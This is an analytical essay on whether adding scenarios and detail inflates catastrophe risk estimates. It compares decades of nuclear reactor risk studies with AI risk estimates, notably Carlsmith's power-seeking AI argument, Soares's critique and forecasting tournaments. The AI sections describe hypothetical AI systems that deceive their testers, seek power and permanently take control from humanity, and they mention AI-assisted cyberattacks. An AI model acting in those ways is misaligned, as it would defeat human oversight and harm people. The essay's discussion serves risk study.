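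The result also depends on how analysts divide events. Under Buffon's threshold, a one in 5,000 chance of a catastrophe counts. If analysts split the catastrophe into four equally likely versions, each has a one in 20,000 chance, and they would ignore all four. Like scenario inflation, this added detail would change the estimated risk for reasons unrelated to the evidence, but it would lower the estimate instead of raising it. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but the probability of each possible payment is below the threshold.

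Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the two ends except to break ties. All versions of the catastrophe then count together, so splitting it up no longer matters. But the repaired rule still gives strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is one in 10,000, the rule ranks a chance slightly below that of killing everyone on Earth as better than a chance slightly above it of killing one person. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (the philosophers' name for ignoring small probabilities), argues that any precise version either still lets tiny probabilities dominate or leads to circular preferences.

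Small risks can also add up across people. If a chemical gives each of 5 million people an independent one in a million chance of dying, a threshold applied to each person would ignore the risk, but the chance of at least one death is over 99 per cent. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that the threshold must cover everyone affected over time, including people affected by other risks, and that no real decision-maker can work that out. According to Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Terje Aven and a co-author replied that the principle is still useful in practice. Both claims may be true, since thresholds can save regulators work even if they make a poor theory of rational choice.

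Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small chances in the world from small degrees of belief that reflect ignorance. The distinction is useful because a lottery ticket's odds of one in 10 million are well established, while the same figure for an unfamiliar catastrophe may mean little more than "very unlikely". But poor evidence alone is a weak reason for rounding down, because evidence too poor to distinguish one in a million from zero may also be too poor to distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000.

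### Limiting how much an outcome can count

Another way to stop an extreme outcome from dominating is bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on how bad any outcome can be. One simple formula counts n deaths as B × n / (n + B), where B is the ceiling. With B at 1 million, the expected loss is 99 for the regional accident and 1 for extinction. This reverses the ranking, but only because of the chosen ceiling, and extinction ranks first again if B is above about 100 million.

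Under the low ceiling, the deaths of 8 billion people are only twice as bad as the deaths of 1 million, so a certain loss of 1 million lives is about as bad as an even chance of losing everyone. Few people would accept these implications, and Beckstead and Thomas consider such gambling with terrible outcomes an especially implausible result of timidity.

Bounded theories also make the importance of a disaster depend on unrelated events. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of good lives in remote galaxies, which would use up most of the available value and leave little reason to help people here. With the formula above, if past disasters had already killed 99 million people, another 10,000 deaths would count as only about one death.

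### Accepting the result

The remaining option is to accept that extinction ranks first. People already act on small probabilities of large benefits, and EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks with voting, where one ballot very rarely decides the result. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that people should treat each decision as part of a long series, and that all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value throughout. This is persuasive when the events are common enough to average out. But a government that faces a separate one in a million risk in each of 1,000 decisions has a 99.9 per cent chance of never seeing any of them happen, and extinction would end the series.

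Beckstead and Thomas show that when the stakes have no limit, under weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to every finite reward. An assessor who counts only the 8 billion people now alive avoids this because the stakes are limited, but would still have to let an uncheckable one-in-a-million estimate outweigh a well-supported estimate of 1 per cent for a less severe outcome.

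Many claims about AI risk do not depend on accepting such tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the mugging objection by pointing out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A well-founded estimate of 10 per cent passes every threshold above, and the AI disaster still far outweighs the regional accident even with the ceiling of 1 million. But tiny probabilities can still add up to a large total, as with the 200 scenarios whose sum was 20 per cent and whose real probability might have been 0.1.

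## What happened to reactor accident estimates as analysis deepened

Nuclear reactors have the longest record for testing whether deeper analysis inflates risk estimates. American agencies have estimated the harm from a severe reactor accident since 1957, starting with one imagined disaster and ending with models of every source of radioactivity on a site. Broadly, the estimated frequency of accidents rose when analysts added causes they had left out, and the estimated harm fell when they modelled how radioactive material escapes.

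### The "maximum credible accident"

Before regulators had such models, they relied on the "maximum credible accident", or GAU in German. Radkau traces the term to internal documents of the US Atomic Energy Commission from 1959, when hardly anyone had run a civilian reactor. He found no sign that it was based on experiments or theoretical work, and thinks officials simply needed a standard for approving plants. They borrowed the logic of a load test. A bridge that can carry 60 railway wagons can also carry 30, so one test covers all lighter loads. But reactor accidents differ in kind as well as size, so a plant that survives a burst pipe may still fail in a fire.

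In the early 1960s, American and West German specialists settled on the worst accident that designers had to show a plant could withstand. In this accident, the main cooling system fails and the reactor overheats, with emergency cooling ready to take over. The concept made no allowance for ageing materials or for outside events such as floods and storms.

Some experts knew how arbitrary this was. Clifford Beck, who led the American commission's hazard evaluation branch, told a conference in 1959 that nobody could define a credible accident objectively and that "it is never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined". He wanted massive containment buildings and sites far from cities to protect against accidents the analysts had missed. During the 1960s, reactor specialists came to see a meltdown that damaged the containment building as realistic, but by then companies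 and governments had invested billions of dollars. Ludwig Merz, a leading member of the West German Reactor Safety Commission in that decade, told Radkau in 1981 that the GAU had been a fiction for the licensing process.

### From one disaster to a range of accidents

The main American estimates measured different things, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Early deaths are those that radiation causes soon after an accident, rather than later through cancer.

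| Study | Method | Worst case or main result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 (1957) | Half the core escapes, with no containment and the worst weather | 3,400 deaths | Judgments from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion |
| WASH-740 update (1964–65, unpublished at the time) | A similar exercise for larger reactors | 45,000 deaths | None published |
| Reactor Safety Study, WASH-1400 (1975) | Event trees and fault trees for two plants | About 3,300 early deaths, at 1 in 1 billion | Core melt: about 1 in 20,000 |
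| Sandia siting study (1982) | Standard releases applied to real sites | About 50,000 deaths at Indian Point, New York | Largest release: assumed to be 1 in 100,000 |
| NUREG-1150 (1990) | Separate models of five plants | A range of outcomes for each plant | Core damage from internal causes: about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 3,000 |
| SOARCA (2012) | Detailed simulation of selected accidents at two plants | Almost no early deaths | Mostly accidents above 1 in 1 million |
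| Full-scope site study (drafts to 2026) | All hazards and radioactive sources at one site | Almost no early deaths | Core damage: about 1 in 6,700 |

The 1957 report concentrated on consequences. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* points out that the report had no proper calculation of probability, and the judgments of probability it gave differ by a factor of 10,000. The update's estimate of deaths was 13 times as high, while its estimates of injuries and property damage were a little more than double. Its analysts were considering the larger reactors that companies were then designing, which hold more radioactive material, so this growth reflects a change in the technology rather than scenario inflation.

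The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, replaced the single disaster scenario with a curve showing the probability of accidents of different sizes. Its estimated probability of a core melt was five times the top of the 1957 range, though the 1957 judgments concerned a major release, and most core melts would cause few or no early deaths. The worst case in the study's summary was almost the same as in 1957, but the study calculated its probability as one in a billion. Detailed analysis had therefore made a serious accident look more likely, but it also suggested that very few such accidents would be as large as the one described in 1957.

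In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, which gave readers good reason to put a much wider range around the estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

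For the 1982 figure, analysts at Sandia National Laboratories calculated what a few standard releases would do at different American plants. The estimate of 50,000 deaths combines the largest release with the worst conditions at Indian Point, which is only about 35 miles north of Manhattan. It is easy to misread as the discovery of a worse accident. The figure is useful for deciding where to build reactors, but the frequency in the table is for the release alone. The chance of 50,000 deaths would be much lower, because the weather would also have to be unfavourable.

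### Fires, earthquakes and shared failures

For NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined five plants but included external causes of accidents for only two. It also left out accidents in spent fuel pools and accidents that damage more than one reactor (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had complained that plant risk studies were overly optimistic because they looked only at damage to the reactor core.

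The Commission's latest study is meant to fill these gaps. It covers two nearly identical reactors, their fuel pools and a dry storage facility at an unnamed American site. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026), staff issued the draft summary volume on 20 May 2026 and took comments until 20 July. They had already released 21 draft reports. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025) caution that limits on time, resources and plant information forced them to simplify some parts of the study.

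A 2023 draft from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how much the added causes matter. The figures are the expected number of core damage accidents in 100,000 years of operation for one reactor running at power.

| Cause | Plant as it was in 2012 | With later safety equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal failures and floods | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Fires | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| High winds | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Earthquakes | 1.1 | 0.85 |
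| Total | 15 | 9.3 |

The Commission's benchmark is 10. The 2012 plant would have met it comfortably if the analysis had counted only internal failures and floods, but including fires raises the figure to 12.6, above the benchmark. Adding fires corrects the estimate rather than inflating it, because fires could damage the plant whether or not anyone modelled them.

The second column includes better pump seals and portable backup equipment. The Commission's analysts used expert judgment to choose the failure probabilities for this equipment, assuming for example that it would fail half the time after a fire or an earthquake. When they assumed instead that it never failed, the reduction in core damage frequency rose from 13 to 18 per cent for fires and from 21 to 45 per cent for earthquakes. The judgment therefore matters little for fires but much more for earthquakes.

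Shared causes have a larger effect on accidents at both reactors. Cooper and Kuritzky put the chance of core damage at one reactor at 1.25 in 10,000 per year, slightly below the total in the earlier draft. If the two reactors failed independently, the chance of core damage at both in the same year would be about one in 64 million. Cooper and Kuritzky's estimate is 1.3 in 100,000, more than 800 times higher. Earthquakes cause about 7 per cent of the core damage at a single reactor, but 53 per cent of the accidents that damage both. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because they generally assumed that an earthquake strong enough to break a part in one reactor would break the matching part in the other.

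The site study also contains a small but clear case of inflation. A large release from a reactor requires core damage, so it can't be more frequent than core damage. Yet in the draft, earthquakes cause an estimated 1.2 large releases in 100,000 years and only 1.1 cases of core damage. All releases, large and small, add up to 1.5. The Commission's analysts call this "frequency inflation" and attribute it to the very high failure probabilities of many components in a severe earthquake or fire. When failures are that likely, the accident sequences overlap and the sum counts some accidents more than once. The analysts warn readers about the effect, which would be hard to notice in an assessment that reported only the total.

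### Why the estimated harm fell

The same site study finds very little risk of early death. Only about 1 per cent of core damage accidents lead to a large release before people can leave. Most of the others eventually breach the containment building, but the Commission's analysts expect enough warning for an effective evacuation. They calculate that people living near the plant have a less than one in a trillion chance of early death per reactor-year, which is more than half a million times below the Commission's safety goal. The chance of dying of cancer from an accident is about a thirtieth of the Commission's goal for cancer deaths, or a fiftieth with the later equipment.

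These margins depend partly on when the simulated accident ends. The analysts simulated seven days of each accident but assumed little benefit from repairs late in that period. When they ended the simulations after about two days, the cancer margin rose from 50 to about 150. Stopping that early would be reasonable if crews could bring the plant under control within two days, but the shorter simulations do not show that they could.

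A reactor accident can do a lot of harm even if it kills few people. In the model, people avoid high doses by leaving their homes, sometimes for a long time, and these protective measures cause most of the economic damage. An assessment that counts only deaths would miss most of the harm from the Fukushima accident, which displaced more than 100,000 people but caused no known early deaths from radiation.

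### What SOARCA left out

SOARCA, short for State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, had reached similar conclusions in 2012. The Commission's analysts simulated selected accidents at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study. They found that the accidents would develop more slowly than earlier studies had assumed and release much less radioactive material.

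SOARCA's analysts generally selected groups of accidents with at least a one in a million chance per reactor-year, or one in 10 million if radioactive material could bypass the containment building. Critics objected that this excluded the rare accidents with the largest releases, so the estimated consequences looked low partly because of which accidents the analysts chose to simulate. Comparing the results with those of the 1982 Sandia study was especially misleading, since its analysts had deliberately included a very large release.

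The Commission replied that SOARCA was a study of important accidents, not an estimate of the total risk, and that accidents below its frequency limits were too rare to contribute much. Its analysts had made an exception at Surry for a leak outside the containment building that fell below the limits, because earlier studies had identified it as potentially serious. A rare accident can still account for most of the expected loss if it does enough harm, so the Commission's second point holds only if the excluded accidents would not be that harmful.

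The later site study provides a partial test, because its analysts considered more than a few selected accidents. They still found almost no early deaths, which suggests that better modelling and assumptions about evacuation account for most of the reduction since 1982. The early risk that remained close to the site came mainly from leaks that bypass the containment building. The critics were right that a rare kind of accident can dominate the worst outcomes, but including it did not make the total early risk large at this site. The result may not apply to a plant where evacuation would be slower.

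The nuclear industry draws a stronger conclusion. Writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's American trade association, Anderson argues in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report* (2026) that the site study confirms SOARCA and that research has removed unnecessary conservatism from risk assessments. She credits the industry's portable equipment strategy with roughly halving the frequency of core damage. The 2023 draft gives a 38 per cent reduction for a reactor at power, even with the new pump seals included. Anderson also asks the Commission not to require full-scope studies of existing plants, though it took such a study to show that fires were almost as important as internal failures.

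### Three accidents and the lists

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the sealing material. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, though operators kept the core covered by other means. The plant had several backup systems, but many of their cables ran close together, so analysts who multiplied the systems' failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance of losing them all at once. In the 2012 version of the site study, fires account for about two-fifths of all core damage.

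The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed a different kind of omission. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water. Licensing had followed the maximum credible accident approach and concentrated on the break of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had already found that smaller leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk. Its more detailed list of accidents was therefore a better guide than the one used in licensing, even though critics had good reason to doubt the study's probabilities.

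Three Mile Island also gave some support to lower estimates of harm. The containment building held despite the partial meltdown, and very little radioactive material escaped. This encouraged research into how much a damaged reactor would release. The political lesson in West Germany was more pessimistic. Radkau describes a parliamentary commission, set up the day after the accident, on which supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that calculated frequencies for the very worst accidents were unreliable and that a low probability did not justify playing down extreme consequences.

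In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which operated the Fukushima nuclear plant, used a government assessment of possible earthquakes to estimate that a tsunami there could reach up to about 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's design assumed a wave of less than 6 metres. Managers regarded the result as too speculative to act on and asked an engineering society to study the method. In March 2011, a tsunami of roughly the estimated height flooded the site and knocked out most of its backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

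A longer list of scenarios would not have helped at Fukushima unless the company had acted on it. Managers reasonably questioned the calculation, since no tsunami of that size was known to have come from the part of the fault it used. But the company could have protected its backup generators while experts debated it. That would probably have cost far less than a wall against the full wave, and it would also have helped against smaller floods.

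### Predicted and observed core damage

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that catastrophic reactor accidents have happened orders of magnitude more often than official assessments predicted. In their account, regulators rely on calculated reliability to treat such accidents as "hypothetical" and leave them out of decisions about siting and emergency planning. They say that claims of more than a million reactor-years between catastrophic failures are now common, and cite the French manufacturer Areva, which estimated that core damage in its new EPR design would occur about once in 1.6 million years.

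The size of the gap depends on which prediction is tested. The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major core damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which destroyed five reactors. The table counts Fukushima as one accident, because a single tsunami caused it, and assumes that accidents happen independently at a constant rate.

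| Predicted frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | About 1 in 760,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 6,700 (site study, 2012 plant) | 3 | 58% |

A frequency of one in a million is clearly wrong for the whole fleet, but the record doesn't refute Areva's figure, because almost all of the reactor-years come from older designs. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate looks too low, though not absurdly so, and it left out or barely treated several causes that later analysts added. The site study matches the record very closely, but this is partly luck, because it describes one American plant, while the record includes a Soviet reactor of a very different design and many plants that operators have since improved. Counting five damaged reactors instead of three accidents would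 also raise the observed rate to one in 4,000.

On this evidence, the longer lists brought estimated frequencies closer to experience. Downer and Ramana are still right that experience can't confirm the very low frequencies claimed for new designs. They note that each design has so few reactors that collecting enough data would take thousands of years. The record is also much less informative about the size of releases than about the frequency of core damage, because three accidents are too few to establish how often the worst releases occur.

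### Technologies with less operating experience

The history of reactor risk estimates is evidence against the general claim that deeper analysis inflates risk. Many of the added scenarios were real risks that earlier analyses had omitted, and closer study lowered estimates of some of the most extreme consequences. But these corrections relied on advantages that a new technology may lack. Engineers could test fuel and cables in laboratories, calculate how much radioactive material a core contained, and learn from accidents that destroyed reactors, since the industry survived to study them.

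A short record without accidents can't show which added scenarios are justified. After 100 system-years without a catastrophe, analysts could add scenarios that raised the estimate from 0.01 to 1 per cent a year, and the record would be compatible with both figures. They would have to judge each scenario by the evidence for its mechanism. Better modelling lowered the estimated harm from reactor accidents largely because releases were slow, buildings were strong and there was time to evacuate, so analysts shouldn't assume it will do the same for other technologies.

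## Whether AI catastrophe estimates show the same growth

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no accident record like the one reactor analysts could check their figures against. They rely on chains of argument, forecasters' opinions and, more recently, models of particular attacks. Adding detail can change the result of each method, but in the most closely argued case, critics think the added detail made the risk look too small.

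### A catastrophe in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the worry that people will lose control of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

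The last column shows the figures that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI, gave in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running total | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
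| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Soares's figures multiply to about 69 per cent. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill everyone.

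Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 per cent partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before a system was widely used, unless the system deceived its testers. He gave the fifth 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humans losing control. He thought the world might respond effectively at that point, though he was far from certain.

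Because the probabilities are multiplied together, small changes in them can change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

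In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he didn't say in it which premises had changed. In his exchange with Soares, he said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage from misbehaving AI may be more closely linked to humanity losing control than he had assumed. Doubling that figure to 80 per cent would double the total. Evidence about AI progress could also raise the total without adding a scenario. If such systems clearly became possible and affordable, the first premise would rise to 100 per cent and the total to 7.9 per cent.

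### Why extra steps can lower a total

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought the figure much too low, and he blamed part of the difference on the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain may give each step a probability of about 50 per cent. Three such steps multiply to 12.5 per cent and six to 1.6 per cent, so the number of steps largely determines the answer. Soares and his colleagues call this the multi-stage fallacy.

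The error is failing to raise the later probabilities enough. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Before any step happens, each has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the later steps are more likely than 50 per cent.

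| Step | Chance seen from the start | Chance once the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
| All three | 12.5% if multiplied | 36.5% |

Carlsmith asked for the right kind of probability, because each of his figures assumes that the earlier premises are true. But he acknowledged that people may find it hard to imagine having learned that those premises were true, and may treat the steps as less connected than they are.

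Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. That is close to his original 5.1%, but it is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew the first answer, tried to keep his figures consistent, and warned that he was used to thinking in six steps. Soares's estimate rose from 69% with six premises to 77% with three, which he took as a sign that he had not fully avoided the bias.

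Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates differ from each other far more than either man's estimate differs between versions, so the number of steps probably explains only a small part of their disagreement. Most of it concerns how hard AI will be to control and how well society will respond. Carlsmith attributed the disagreement to being more optimistic than Soares about many separate questions.

Carlsmith also defended the method. Some events require many things to happen, such as his example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who gave that story a single probability would probably overestimate it. He argued that an analyst has to divide the problem in a way that matches its real structure, and that a common cause behind several steps should become a premise itself. More than one division may still be defensible. *A Review of the Evidence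 for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, covers closely related ground with different claims, including the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

### Why extra routes can raise it

To guard against the effects of wording, Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of how humanity could avoid this catastrophe. It does so if any one of the six premises is false, and his figures put the chance of that at about 95 per cent. Soares replied that this was the same argument in reverse. A cautious person who gives each premise a 50 per cent chance of being false will conclude that humanity has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

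Soares suggested a chain for survival instead, in which humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research community that takes the problem seriously. If these conditions had probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival would be 22.5 per cent. He stressed that these were not his own figures. Guesses that look equally moderate can therefore produce a high or a low risk estimate, depending on whether disaster or survival is assumed to require every step.

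*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which Soares later posted under the username So8res (2022), gives a longer list of things that must go right. Some concern the state of the world. For example, a careful organisation must have enough time to make its system safe before a careless one builds its own. Others concern the research, and one is that people must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the organisations, which must recognise a false solution under heavy social and time pressure and keep their technology from leaking. Soares put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive at above 90 per cent.

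Soares acknowledged that this argument is open to the same objection as Carlsmith's. If humanity solves one of these problems, it is probably more competent than he thought and more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. With the figures in the last table, three things that must go right would have a joint chance of 36.5 per cent, not 12.5. But Soares thought that the common factor, humanity's competence, counted against survival. He cited the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence of how incompetent societies can be, and said that his confidence would collapse if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than about everything else.

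Carlsmith replied to the survival chain that nobody can be sure all three conditions are necessary. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If there is a 70 per cent chance that all three are needed, and a 60 per cent chance of survival otherwise, the overall chance of survival is 0.7 × 22.5 + 0.3 × 60, or about 34 per cent, which is half as high again as the 22.5 per cent estimated when all three are assumed necessary.

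A commenter on Soares's later post, titotal, objected that the argument assumed an early AI system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, but did not list this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, answered that human reasoning has obvious limits that a machine could exceed, and pointed to how quickly a Go-playing program had surpassed 2,500 years of human study. Bensinger's answer gives a reason to expect very capable systems, but skill at Go is weak evidence that an AI could win a conflict with all of humanity.

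MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues more narrowly that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people. It lists many possible advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and claims that any one of them would be enough. But like the 200 scenarios with a shared cause, these advantages add much less to the total if they all depend on the same breakthrough.

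Analysts can therefore legitimately list more routes to disaster when those routes are separate, and more steps when disaster requires them. Neither side can settle the dispute by counting routes or steps, and the evidence about how they are connected is mostly judgment.

### Forecasters who did not converge

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to settle such disagreements through debate. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that 169 people took part. Some were specialists in nuclear weapons, biology, AI or other relevant subjects, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers used teams and cash prizes to encourage careful answers, in the hope that the specialists' knowledge and the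 superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate.

That did not happen. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median answers for disasters of every kind by 2100 were as follows:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The two groups were much further apart, in relative terms, on the more extreme outcome. The specialists thought nearly a third of catastrophes would end in extinction (6 / 20), while the superforecasters thought about one in nine would. Karger and colleagues found large disagreements and little convergence during the tournament. People may keep their views through months of argument for good or bad reasons, so the lack of convergence doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The forecasts also predate the release of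 ChatGPT in November 2022.

The disagreement within a group could be even larger. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader cites the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by the end of 2030 as one in a million. The reported standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points, which is possible only if some superforecasters gave far higher answers.

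The choice between the median and the average then affects the estimate more than almost anything a forecaster could learn. If 49 people say one in a million and one says 10 per cent, the median is one in a million but the average is 0.2 per cent, or 2,000 times higher. One uncertain seismologist similarly influenced the averaged curves for Yucca Mountain. Using the median prevents a single extreme answer from inflating the estimate, but it also means ignoring a single person who has noticed a real danger.

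### Looking for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, one of them, Michael Vermeer, explains that he considered pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than doom from AI. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports his conclusions that AI would be unlikely to cause extinction through nuclear war or climate change, and that pandemics were a bigger threat. Overall, he considered extinction highly unlikely but not impossible, and he still recommended stronger safety measures.

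This kind of study helps limit scenario inflation because each scenario must include a working mechanism. It is much easier to write that an AI system starts a nuclear war than to explain how the war would kill the last people on a remote island. But a war that killed most of humanity would also be a catastrophe, so the probability of extinction can be low even if the probability of catastrophe is much higher.

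The study also leaves much of Carlsmith's argument unaffected, because his fifth premise requires people to lose power permanently, which could happen with most of them still alive. If RAND is right, his estimate should fall only to the extent that it relied on AI killing everyone.

Ruling out routes to catastrophe one at a time also leaves the routes nobody has thought of. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said that stories in which an AI system takes over become harder to tell without tiny self-replicating machines or engineered diseases. He added that "things we can't think of right now" was plausibly the biggest source of danger by far. Both observations seem right, and they explain why a careful search for mechanisms reassures some people but hardly affects those who give most of the probability to unknown routes, since they learn little from the failure of three known ones.

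### Models of AI-assisted attacks

A newer method concentrates on harms for which some data exist. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, present a procedure that a companion study, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios to represent the wider range of attacks, for example by type of attacker, target and method.
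2. Break each scenario into a chain of events.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, from past attacks, threat reports and expert review.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability, such as scores on standard hacking tests.
5. Estimate how much a system with a given score would change each part of the chain.
6. Combine the estimates by drawing a value for each quantity at random from its range, many times over, to obtain a distribution of yearly damage.

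In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 12 each and the success rate to 7 per cent, the expected damage doubles to about $101 million, although none of the three quantities rises by more than 40 per cent.

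Barrett and colleagues found that AI increased the estimated risk across types of attack. In some scenarios it made attackers more capable, and in others it let them attempt more attacks or allowed less skilled people to take part. Knowing how AI adds to the risk is useful even if the totals are wrong, since a defence that stops beginners would do little against a skilled group that had only become faster. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) similarly argues that building such a risk model can reveal a step that attackers would rarely manage without AI, so evaluators know which ability to watch.

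The evidence behind many of the figures is thin. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario in a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. To produce more estimates, Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in place of experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. One expert reviewed each baseline model. This is a reasonable way to test a new method, but it would be a weak basis for a figure that a government had to defend.

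### How many scenarios are enough

Some of the people who build these models have described the models' limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray co-wrote, reports on a workshop of 22 experts. It focuses on AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some ways of losing control of AI.

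Workshop participants worried mainly about omitted scenarios. Modellers can cover only a few, so their totals may systematically understate the risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may produce only a lower bound. They consider this acceptable for finding the most important routes to harm or comparing safety measures, but less suitable for deciding that a system is safe, which requires some idea of how bad things could be. They also report that there is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack methods, and for loss of control there are no past cases to start from.

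If the total is a lower bound, adding a well-supported scenario corrects it, as adding fires did for reactors. But an incomplete list gives a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. Suppose a model puts three scenarios at $50 million a year each, but the true figure for each is $25 million. If the missing scenarios add $40 million a year, the true total is $115 million, which is below the model's "lower bound" of $150 million. The same condition applies to Carlsmith's estimate, which he also called a lower bound.

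Detail within each scenario causes a different problem. Participants doubted that the available evidence justified very complex models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may give a false sense of accuracy. For example, analysts might replace a single guess of "about 20 per cent" with five steps, each with a probability of 70 per cent, which multiply to 16.8 per cent. The new figure looks more precise, but if the probability of each step could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, the result could range from 8 to 33 per cent.

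Connections between the steps are also hard to model. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Treating linked steps as independent makes the whole chain look less likely than it is, as in the case of AI that is either hard or easy to control.

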